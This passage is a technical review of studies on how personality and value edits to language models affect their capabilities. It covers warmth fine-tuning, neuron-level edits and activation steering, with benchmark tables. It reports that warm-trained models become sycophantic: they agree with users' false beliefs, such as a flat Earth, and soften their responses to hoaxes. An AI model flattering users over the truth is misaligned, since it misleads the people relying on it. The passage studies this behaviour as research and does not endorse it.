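The evidence from these six models is limited because Baines and colleagues ran all three capability tests, MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, only on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran only MMLU on the other five. They also list GSM8K among their multiple-choice tests and describe a scorer that reads the probabilities of the answer letters. The model therefore seems to have picked the answer to each arithmetic problem from a list, so a stable GSM8K score doesn't rule out damage to its ability to write out solutions here either.

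The constitution for the control adapter tells the model not to vary on any of the five traits. The adapter still changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that the training procedure has an effect of its own. It made Llama much more likely to apologise after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The increase was almost as large as with the high-agreeableness adapter, so most of the high-agreeableness adapter's effect doesn't depend on raising agreeableness. The control also changed how frustrated Gemma 3 27B sounded when given impossible puzzles.

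Baines and colleagues offer two explanations. Being told not to vary may itself produce a distinct character, perhaps bland and accommodating, or some other part of the procedure may be responsible. They also tried to remove whatever the ten adapters have in common. Treating each adapter as one long vector of weight changes, they found a direction that separated all ten from the unedited model, but shifting the adapters along it also removed the target traits.

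### Warm models that pass the standard tests

Both these studies used standard benchmarks to look for capability loss. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found a large loss of accuracy in models whose benchmark scores had mostly stayed the same.

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, which contained 3,667 chatbot replies. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make each reply warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself. For the four open-weight models, they used LoRA adapters of rank 8. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth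 had nearly stopped rising.

The models answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Averaged over the five models, warmth training raised them by these amounts:

| Test | Increase in errors, points |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
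| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

The average gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points in a regression that adjusted for model and task. The abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes harder conditions in which the user also expressed a feeling or a false belief. For example, the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad.

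The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. The only exception was Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score, which fell by 8.6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages small models more easily. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the even smaller Gemma 3 4B lost only about 1 point on MMLU after Maiya and colleagues' benign character training.

Warm replies were shorter (an average of 734 characters, against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

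### The cold-trained control

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Qwen and GPT-4o barely changed, while Llama 70B improved slightly. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested cold training only on Qwen and Llama 70B.

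The cold-training control is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations isn't harmful in itself. The control is less exact for GPT-4o, because cold training was unstable at the warm model's learning rate and had to use a lower one. A lower rate usually means a smaller edit, which might do less damage whatever the style. For Qwen and Llama 70B, warm and cold training used identical settings.

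The cold model is an imperfect baseline, however, because training a model to be direct may itself make it more accurate, which would exaggerate the contrast with the warm model. An adapter trained on the original replies, with no change of style, would be a better baseline. Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that got worse on MMLU, has no cold version, so it is unclear whether its loss came from warmth or from fine-tuning in general.

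### Lost knowledge or reluctance to contradict

A warm model may have lost some of its knowledge, or it may have become less willing to tell users that they are wrong. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' examples, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of the Earth's shape, so this example suggests the second explanation.

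Several results are consistent with warm models keeping their knowledge but trying to please the user. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, where there is no user to please, mostly held up. The accuracy gap between warm and original models rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of changing the weights, accuracy also fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. When users stated false beliefs, it fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B. A prompt can't remove knowledge from a model, so the prompted models must still have had it.

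But reluctance to contradict the user doesn't explain everything, because about 7 of those 11 points were already present when the user expressed no belief. Some of these plain questions still invite agreement. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack calls it "an interesting response" instead of identifying the claim as a hoax. However, errors also rose by almost 5 points on TriviaQA, which includes questions that don't invite agreement, such as one about the common name of solid carbon dioxide.

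The MedQA result is even more puzzling, because MMLU also contains medical questions. Most models' MMLU scores didn't change, but their MedQA errors rose by 8.6 points. The answer format might be responsible, since a single letter leaves little room for warmth, but GSM8K requires written answers and those scores didn't change either. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task matter.

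Retesting the warm models on MedQA, either by scoring the probability of each answer letter or by instructing them to drop the friendly tone and state only the answer, would help show whether the training damaged recall itself or only changed how the models use their knowledge. Accuracy would recover if only the use had changed.

On present evidence, the model probably keeps most of its knowledge but uses it less well because of its warm manner. This is still a capability loss in practice, since users can't benefit from knowledge that the model doesn't express.

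### Retraining a small part of the model

If warmth training makes a model too agreeable, a developer might want to correct that without retraining the whole network. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by changing about 3% of what they call neurons. They trained a linear classifier to recognise sycophantic replies from sparse-autoencoder features, translated the classifier's weights back into the model's own activations, and selected the positions with the largest weights. They then fine-tuned only the parameters attached to those positions.

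They describe these positions as coordinates of the vector that enters and leaves each MLP. Deng and colleagues edited hidden units instead, so the percentages in the two studies aren't comparable. Each coordinate affects every hidden unit in the layer, so the edit is broader than 3% suggests.

The training loss combines the usual fine-tuning term with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model and a term for the entropy of the predictions. The KL penalty is meant to preserve general ability. If it is computed only on the training conversations, it does not directly protect arithmetic or other skills those conversations don't use.

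The main comparison measures how often the model prefers a sycophantic answer to a neutral one. On the 2-billion-parameter model, this rate changed as follows:

| Topic | Original | After retraining about 3% | After retraining 48 attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 50.1% |

Scores improved on two topics and became much worse on politics. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because a model choosing between the two answers at random would also score 50%. The edited models may have stopped deferring to the user, or they may have become worse at telling the answers apart. All the tests in this comparison measure sycophancy, so they can't show which explanation is right. Running MMLU and GSM8K on the same models would give a first indication.

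The last column shows *supervised pinpoint tuning*, an existing method that retrains only the attention heads with the most influence on sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which it preserved general capabilities. In their own trial it hardly changed the model's preferences on these three topics, so a stable capability score there would be little evidence that a narrow edit can change preferences without reducing capabilities.

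## Capability after edits to values

Researchers edit values with much the same tools they use for personality traits. Most of the edits below lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points, but a few lowered them by 7, 16 or 20 points. Only one of the research groups tested whether the edited models could still write out a solution to a problem.

### How researchers build and score a value edit

Edits to values usually start from a set of paired texts. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, had GPT-4o write 100 pairs for each of the ten Schwartz values. In each pair, one text shows someone acting on the value, and the other keeps the setting and sentence structure but has the person do the opposite. When they asked for texts for and against security without matching them, the favourable ones were often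 about digital or financial matters, and the two sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words, compared with 17 for the matched pairs. A vector built from the unmatched texts would partly push the model towards talking about computers and money.

The experimenter then computes a direction from the model's activations on these texts. CAA uses the mean difference. The alternative is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier like the one in Ju and colleagues' personality edit, and use its weights $w$ as the direction.

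The *control success rate* is the percentage of replies that a judge model rates as favouring the target value, on questions such as whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. Yang and colleagues, who developed the value-neuron edit NeVA, instruct the judge to count a reply as a failure if it weighs pros and cons, so a successful edit has to make the model take a side. Chat models often weigh pros and cons, which helps to explain why unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 6% for the value "achievement".

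### How NeVA selects and changes neurons

NeVA uses Jin and colleagues' text pairs and works in four steps:

1. Train a probe at every layer on 70% of the data, and keep only layers where it classifies at least 95% of the rest correctly. For Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues edited layers 11 to 26.
2. For each neuron $k$ in those layers, compute $s_k = \cos(v_k, w)$, the similarity between the pattern $v_k$ that the neuron writes to the residual stream and the probe's direction.
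3. Keep the neurons with the largest $|s_k|$, usually the top 3% in each layer.
4. While the model runs, change each selected neuron's activation with the multiplication rule from the first section.

At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.9$, the edit nearly doubles a neuron's positive activation if the neuron's pattern points towards the value, and cuts it by nine-tenths if the pattern points away. In Llama-3-8B, the edit applies to about 6,900 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, whereas Deng and colleagues' personality edits change tens of thousands.

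The selection rule doesn't account for what else a neuron adds to the stream. If the patterns pointed in random directions, a similarity of only about 0.035 would put a neuron in the top 3%, because the stream is 4,096 numbers wide. The real cut-off may be higher, but most of what a selected neuron adds probably has little to do with the value. As a control, Yang and colleagues edited the same number of random neurons, which hardly changed the model's values. They give no MMLU score for this control, so it doesn't show whether amplifying and suppressing any 3% of neurons would have lowered the score as much.

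### MMLU scores after raising each value

Yang and colleagues raised each of the ten values in three models and averaged the MMLU scores. The table shows the unedited scores and the changes in percentage points. ConVA is Jin and colleagues' steering method, which uses the probe's direction.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
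| CAA | −0.7 | +0.7 | −6.9 |
| ConVA | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| NeVA | −1.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

In Yang and colleagues' Qwen results, CAA caused a decline nearly three times as large as fine-tuning did. This contradicts their claim that fine-tuning caused the largest decline on every model.

NeVA lost at most 1.6 MMLU points, and this small loss isn't due to weak edits, since NeVA had the highest control success rate for all ten values on Llama-3-8B. For achievement, its rate was 52%, compared with 28% for ConVA, which had the same average MMLU loss. CAA lost less than either on this model, but the difference is small. If Yang and colleagues used the full MMLU test, the unpaired 95% margin of error for a single edit's loss is about 1.1 points.

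CAA's loss on Qwen may come from stronger steering. Yang and colleagues set the multiplier separately for each value and model, and it averaged 0.26 for Qwen, compared with 0.19 for Llama-3-8B and 0.16 for Llama-2-13B. But they don't report relative strength, so these multipliers may not be comparable. The average loss also doesn't show how much each edit contributed, which matters to a developer who wants to raise only one value. All ten edits might have caused a loss of about 7 points each, or two might have caused a loss of 35 points each and the other eight none.

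The capability loss from fine-tuning may have little to do with values. On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning barely raised some values, including power and conformity, but the average MMLU score still fell by 2.7 points. A neutral control adapter would show how much of that drop comes from fine-tuning itself.

### Fluency judged by grammar alone

More than 97% of NeVA's replies on Llama-3-8B were fluent for every value, while CAA and fine-tuning noticeably reduced fluency for several values. Selecting more neurons seems to reduce NeVA's fluency slightly. For the value "achievement", selecting 5% of neurons instead of 3% raised control success from 52% to 64% and lowered fluency from 98% to 93%, but with 100 replies per setting, the drop in fluency could be due to chance.

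Jin and colleagues had three people rate 100 replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat for each steering method. The raters found 85–86% of CAA's replies fluent, compared with 99–100% for both ConVA and prompting. In one CAA reply, the model recommended celebrating "traditional holays". The raters' majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on 98% of the replies.

But these fluency rates measure only grammar. Both groups tell the judge to ignore whether the content is correct or complete, so a grammatical reply that strays from the question gets full marks. One of Yang and colleagues' examples comes close to this. A user asks whether David should help a friend move if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. After the benevolence edit, the model answers "Of course!" and then lists ways to help, such as gathering boxes and renting a truck. The value has changed as intended, but most of the reply answers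 a different question.

### Conflicting results for ConVA

In Yang and colleagues' tests, ConVA changed MMLU scores by −1.6 to +0.7 points. Jin and colleagues, who invented the method, found that it lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 47.6% to 27.2%, which is close to guessing. Both results are for ConVA without its *gate*, a separate classifier that switches the edit on only for prompts related to the target value.

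Like Ju and colleagues' personality edit, ConVA makes the smallest shift along $w$ that raises the probe's probability to a set threshold. Unlike that edit, it shifts every token, including those of the question. It also acts in every layer with an accurate probe except the last five layers, where steering tended to make the text less fluent. An astronomy question is unrelated to tradition or hedonism, so the probe may well give its tokens a low probability, and ConVA would then shift all of them.

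The two groups used nearly the same thresholds, between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the value, but they tested different models, and the same threshold can require a much larger push in one model than in another. They also used different questions. Jin and colleagues used about 460 questions from four MMLU subjects (jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics). That is enough to show that a 20-point fall isn't noise, but the result may not hold for other subjects.

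Another possibility is that Yang and colleagues' version of ConVA was weaker, since a weaker edit would do less damage. They found that it raised values less consistently than CAA on Llama-3-8B, whereas Jin and colleagues found that ConVA beat CAA for most values on the same model. The groups used different judge models and instructions, though, so their control success rates aren't directly comparable.

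With the gate, Jin and colleagues measured a score of 45.5%, a loss of 2.1 points that is within the margin of error. This is weak evidence about the edited model's abilities, because they chose subjects unrelated to the ten values and the gate kept the edit off for most questions. If a user asks for help with a budget and mentions wanting financial security, the gate may turn the edit on, and the ungated score is then more relevant.

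### Lowering values with survey answers

Nie and colleagues did the opposite, using their survey-based fine-tuning to lower one value at a time. They combined 594 first-person statements with differently worded survey questions into about 16,000 examples and trained one LoRA adapter per value. The table shows scores before training and the average score across the ten adapters.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
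|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | 80.44 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | 77.79 | 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | 88.55 | 87.22 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that there was no catastrophic loss, and the figures support this. But all six averages fell, and the MMLU losses of 1.3 to 2.3 points are probably real if the researchers used the full test. The GSM8K losses of 0.2 to 2.0 points are within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison, which is about 3 points.

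The stable GSM8K scores suggest that the edited models still reasoned in writing, even though every training reply was a single number. Small models need the working to solve such problems, so accuracy would probably have fallen sharply if the models had often written only an answer. Because the scores come from flexible matching, they don't show whether the models still put the answer where the prompt asked for it. Nie and colleagues give no strict score that would show this.

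The averages also include adapters that barely worked. On new survey statements, Falcon's benevolence adapter lowered the target rating by 2.58 points on a scale from 1 to 6, but its hedonism adapter had no effect. An adapter that doesn't change the value it targets might also leave MMLU and GSM8K scores nearly unchanged, so the average could understate the loss from a successful edit.

### When a task depends on the edited value

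Nie and colleagues also tested some of the edited models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model picks numbered actions. They prompted the model to complete a list of achievements and score as many points as possible. Lowering how much the models valued achievement reduced the game score by 7.3 for Qwen, 3.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Falcon, compared with control adapters trained on unchanged ratings.

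They interpret this as the value edit carrying over into behaviour. The models may have kept the skill to win but pursued points less consistently. The change still matters for capability because the prompt explicitly asked for points, and a developer who wants a less ambitious character may not want one that is worse at following such instructions. The evidence is limited, however, because lowering the value placed on power, which is less directly linked to scoring points, also changed the scores, by +6.6 for Qwen, −2.2 for Llama and −5.2 for Falcon. Some of the changes may therefore be noise or a general effect of the training.

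### Differences between values and between directions

How much capability an edit removes can depend heavily on the value being edited. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares steering towards honesty with steering towards compassion. With a method called StTP, honesty steering lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.3-70B by 16 points at the chosen strength, while compassion steering largely preserved it. The paper attributes this loss to the model's activations on neutral text falling on the dishonest side of StTP's decision boundary, which makes the method "correct" harmless text too. Ungated ConVA could fail in the same way. Another method in the comparison, StMP, stayed within about 3 points of the baseline for both values, so making a model more honest doesn't have to cause a large loss.

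Capability loss can also depend on whether an edit raises or lowers a value. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered models along five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They tested 11 models on the same 2,000 MMLU questions. At a relative steering strength of 0.2, the largest loss was 2.25 points, and nine models lost less than 1 point whether the steering raised or lowered a value. At 0.4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.9 points when they lowered a value and 0.7 when they raised it. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. The base version of Mistral-7B lost over 4 points either way.

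These tests probably understate the damage steering could do in a conversation. Yu and colleagues changed only the last token of the prompt, at one layer, and read the answer from the letter probabilities, so errors could not build up. They also report one result per model rather than one per value. One of the nine stable models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26% before any steering, which is the level of guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall.

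None of the studies of Schwartz values measured capability both after raising values and after lowering them. Yang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues only raised them. Nie and colleagues trained adapters to do each, but tested MMLU and GSM8K only after lowering values.

### Whether value edits cost less than personality edits

The results don't show that value edits reduce capability less than personality edits do. On MMLU, NeVA's losses of up to 1.6 points are similar to those Ju and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues found after personality steering. The largest losses from personality edits appeared on GSM8K and BBH, and none of the groups that steered values used either test. Many of those groups measured a different kind of side effect. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, for example, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) amplified single sparse-autoencoder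 features 100-fold and tracked how 17 values changed.

Of the results in this section, only Nie and colleagues' GSM8K scores cover written solutions, and those scores are for adapters. The losses were small, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models likewise kept most of their arithmetic accuracy after fine-tuning.

NeVA may do less damage than Deng and colleagues' personality edit, because it changes fewer neurons and leaves inactive ones alone. Both groups used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so running NeVA on GSM8K would give a fairly direct comparison. Until someone runs that test, developers should treat the effect of value steering on multi-step reasoning as unknown.

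## Weight edits and activation steering compared

In the NeVA tests, fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores more than CAA did on two models and less on the third. A developer can't infer from this which kind of edit is safer, because the edits differed in strength and in several other ways. Weight edits and activation steering are formally more similar than one might expect from their names.

### A steering vector as a change to a bias term

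A language model does most of its work in linear layers. Each one multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the *bias*. If a steering program adds $\alpha v$ to the output at every position, the result is

$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

Adding a scaled steering vector $\alpha v$ to a linear layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore treat a steering vector as a special case of a weight edit. For example, the last linear layer of a Llama block has no bias, and its output goes straight into the residual stream. A developer could add $\alpha v$ as a bias there and save the model, which would then behave like the steered one without separate steering code.

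Steering is equivalent to adding a bias only if the same vector is added at every token position. The original form of contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the vector only after the user's prompt, whereas a new bias would also change how the model processes the prompt.

A fixed steering vector is a very restricted weight edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. A rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16 times as many.

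In practice, weight edits and activation steering differ in how the developer finds the change, how many parts of the model it applies to and whether it depends on the input. CAA finds its vector by averaging and usually applies it at one layer, while fine-tuning adjusts many layers by gradient descent. But a developer can also train steering vectors by gradient descent. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains one vector per layer, starting from zero, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

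Whether the edit depends on the input could matter more for capability. A LoRA adapter adds $BAh$ to a layer's output, which varies with $h$ and is zero if $h$ is orthogonal to every row of $A$. A fixed vector adds the same shift to a digit in a long division as to a word in a joke. An adapter can therefore, in principle, leave arithmetic unaffected in a way that a fixed vector can't, but training on personality dialogues doesn't specifically encourage this.

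Steering can depend on the input too. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the fact that a persona prompt also changes a model's activations. They took replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under a prompt asking for sycophancy, ran them through the model with and without that prompt, and compared the activations. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and hardly any on others. Their steering method imitates this by computing a separate strength for each token from its activation $A$:

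$$A' = A + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot A + c)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $w$ and $c$ are trained numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A neuron works in much the same way, adding one pattern to the stream in proportion to how strongly another is present. The method therefore amounts to adding one neuron to each steered layer, which is also a weight edit.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyzed how closely steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning an MLP. In most current models, an MLP with input $h$ outputs $W_d m$, where $m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Small changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ affect the output much like a small change to $h$. Changing $W_d$ adds the term $(\Delta W_d)m$, which steering can reproduce only if it is applied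 after the MLP. When they steered after the whole layer, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters.

A trained function computed those edits from the activations, so the result doesn't carry over to a fixed vector. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and a strong trait edit may be too large for it.

### Training method against form

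Xu and colleagues varied the form of an edit separately from the method used to find it. They edited one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Qwen2.5-7B by changing a whole weight matrix, adding a LoRA adapter to that matrix, or adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. They trained each form with ordinary fine-tuning, with RePS (an existing method that trains on preferences between replies), and with their own method, SPLIT, which combines a term that protects text quality with a reward for preferring the target. For the vector, they also tried the mean difference, which needs no training.

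One of their tests came from AxBench, a benchmark that measures whether an edited model works a given concept into its replies. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any of them is low. The unedited models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

| Method | Gemma, matrix | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, vector | Qwen, matrix | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, vector |
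|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

Training the vector instead of averaging raised its score by 0.4 to 0.7. On Gemma, the form of the edit changed the score by at most 0.1. On Qwen, the vector scored higher than the matrix edit under every training method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two expressed the concept about equally, with concept scores of 1.58 for the vector and 1.54 for the matrix edit, but their harmonic means were 1.58 and 1.13. The matrix edit must therefore have reduced relevance or fluency much more.

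In a second test, on personality, the models chose between answers that did and didn't fit a psychopathic character. The unedited models chose the fitting answer half the time. The mean-difference vector raised this only to 53% and 55%, while trained vectors raised it to 88–99% and the two kinds of weight edit to 96–100%.

The AxBench scores come from only 80 test instructions per model, so small differences may be noise, and Xu and colleagues did not test knowledge or arithmetic. Still, the results suggest that if CAA does worse than a LoRA adapter, the cause may be the averaging rather than the use of activations.

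### Big Five edits on Gemma and Llama

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison for personality traits. They raised each of the Big Five traits in Gemma-2-2B by steering, with LoRA adapters and by prompting. The steering vector was the mean activation difference between high-trait and low-trait replies, applied at one layer. The adapters had rank 64, covered attention and MLP matrices, and were trained only on high-trait replies. The prompt contained examples of all five traits, followed by a request for one.

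A classifier scored the target trait from 0 to 1. The models also answered 350 MMLU questions, 50 from each of seven subjects, reasoning in writing before each answer. The table shows the changes in trait score and in MMLU accuracy, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Trait | Steering, trait | Steering, MMLU | Adapter, trait | Adapter, MMLU | Prompt, trait | Prompt, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
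| Extraversion | +0.64 | −14 | +0.78 | 0 | +0.91 | −6 |
| Agreeableness | +0.44 | −45 | +0.97 | −13 | +0.50 | −7 |
| Neuroticism | +0.50 | −25 | +0.95 | −15 | +0.97 | −8 |
| Openness | +0.10 | −3 | +0.21 | −9 | +0.24 | −7 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.29 | −43 | +0.78 | +1 | +0.81 | −7 |
| *Mean* | +0.39 | −26 | +0.74 | −7 | +0.69 | −7 |

Steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 26 points on average and the adapters lowered it by 7, even though the adapters shifted the traits almost twice as much. In their discussion, Handa and colleagues instead attribute the larger losses to adapters and describe steering as a middle ground between adapters and prompting. Their results section and appendix both agree with the table, so a developer should rely on the figures.

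Their "stability" ranking is no more reliable. It places steering for conscientiousness first among all combinations of method and trait, despite the 43-point loss. The formula averages MMLU changes, expressed as fractions of 1, with changes in a social-bias score that can reach 100, so even a very large drop in MMLU barely affects the result.

The steered model may have scored below chance for two of the traits. Handa and colleagues report changes in accuracy, but not the accuracy of the unedited model. Guessing yields 25%, so the unedited model would have needed to score at least 70% to lose 45 points without falling below chance, and at least 68% to lose 43. Llama-3-8B, a model about four times the size, scored 65.7% in the NeVA tests. Unless the seven subjects were unusually easy, some of the steered replies probably contained no usable answer. Handa and colleagues say that the text stayed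 coherent, but they give no coherence scores.

Izawa and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B. Persona steering badly degraded the text, while MMLU accuracy barely changed. Gemma-2-2B is smaller and had to write out its reasoning, which gave errors more chance to accumulate. The steering strengths may also have differed. Handa and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the best trait score without checking capability, and they don't report relative strength.

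The missing baselines also make the gap between 26 and 7 points harder to interpret. Handa and colleagues compare each method with its own baseline run and note that these baselines differ. A method with a low baseline has less room to fall, so the different baselines might explain part of the gap.

For four of the five traits, the adapters would probably still lose less accuracy than steering if both methods changed the trait equally. The adapters changed those traits more and lost less accuracy, and weakening them to match steering would presumably not increase their loss. The exception is openness, where steering lost less accuracy but also changed the trait only half as much.

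A small reservation is that, as steering gets stronger, trait scores often level off while accuracy is still falling. A slightly weaker steering vector might have kept nearly all of the trait with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but selecting for the highest trait score would have ruled it out.

Handa and colleagues also used GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants. Steering lowered the score by 7.4 points on average and the adapters lowered it by 5.6, a difference of about one question out of 53.

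On Llama-3-8B, MMLU scores fell by 1.2 points with the adapters and 1.6 with prompting, both well within the margin of error. The main table has no steering row for Llama-3-8B, although the abstract lists it among the models tested. The adapters lowered the score much less on Llama than on Gemma, and the same might have been true of steering. The finding that steering reduces capability more than adapters do therefore comes from one model of two billion parameters, with one run per condition.

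The experiment can't show which feature of steering caused the capability loss. Unlike the steering vector, the adapters were trained by gradient descent, changed many weight matrices, and had effects that varied with the input. Training a fixed vector on the same dialogues would separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the other two differences.

### Twenty-three methods on two Gemma models

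In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using their test suite, SteerScope. It covers 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of replies in which one reply expresses the concept and the other doesn't. The table shows results for the English prompts in one part of the suite, which used 50 of the concepts and 20 instructions for each. Each figure is the change from the unedited model in one of the three scores that AxBench uses.

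A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a separate strength for each token, applied at every layer. RePS here is a fixed vector applied at one layer. Yang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, of which 13 and 15 count here, so the full fine-tuning row is less comparable.

| Method | 2B, concept gain | 2B, relevance loss | 2B, fluency loss | 9B, concept gain | 9B, relevance loss | 9B, fluency loss |
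|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
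| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |

A control vector built from shuffled labels changed these scores by less than 0.04, so most of the gaps are far larger than the noise.

The mean-difference vector again did badly. On the 9B model, the LoRA adapter produced more of the concept and lost less relevance and fluency, so it was better even without matching the methods on concept expression. On the 2B model, the adapter lost slightly more relevance, but its concept gain was more than three times as large.

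On the 9B model, the trained steering method A-PSR had practically the same losses as the LoRA adapter but gained more concept expression (1.41 points against 0.82). On the 2B model, A-PSR gained more but also lost more, so neither is clearly better. Yang and colleagues tried many strengths for A-PSR and picked the one with the best combined score, but ran LoRA at a single strength. They also trained the 9B adapter at more than five times the learning rate of the 2B adapter. Most of the trained steering methods gained more on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the adapter gained less, which may mean the adapter was poorly tuned.

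Several methods had nearly equal concept gains, so their relevance losses can be roughly compared. On the 9B model, RePS and A-PSR both gained about 1.4, but RePS lost more than three times as much relevance. A-PSR varies its strength by token, which probably explains part of the difference, but it also acts at every layer instead of one. A single-layer version gained 1.22 and lost 0.33 in relevance, which suggests that both features help. On the 2B model, the model-written prompt matched RePS in concept gain and lost less than a quarter as much relevance.

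Yang and colleagues conclude that no steering method beats that prompt on the balance of effect and side effects. They base this on an average of eleven side-effect measures, including MMLU, competition mathematics and IFEval, on which A-PSR lost 11 to 12% of the available range. Four of the eleven measure social bias or refusals, so the average isn't purely a measure of capability. On concept, relevance and fluency alone, A-PSR did better than the prompt. It raised the harmonic mean of those scores by 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the prompt.

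To check whether the result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally, they reweighted them at random a million times. In more than 99.8% of these draws, no other method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the prompt. A-PSR did have a stronger effect, so the prompt didn't beat it on both measures either. A developer who needs a stronger effect than the prompt can produce may still want to use A-PSR despite its side effects.

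These results may not carry over to personality traits. The concepts were topics and text features, and the model that wrote the training replies was told to include them even at some cost to coherence. Training an edit on such replies teaches the edited model to go off topic. A model can be warm or anxious and still answer the question, so relevance losses for traits could be much smaller. The replies were also at most 128 tokens long, too short to show much of the damage that builds up in longer ones.

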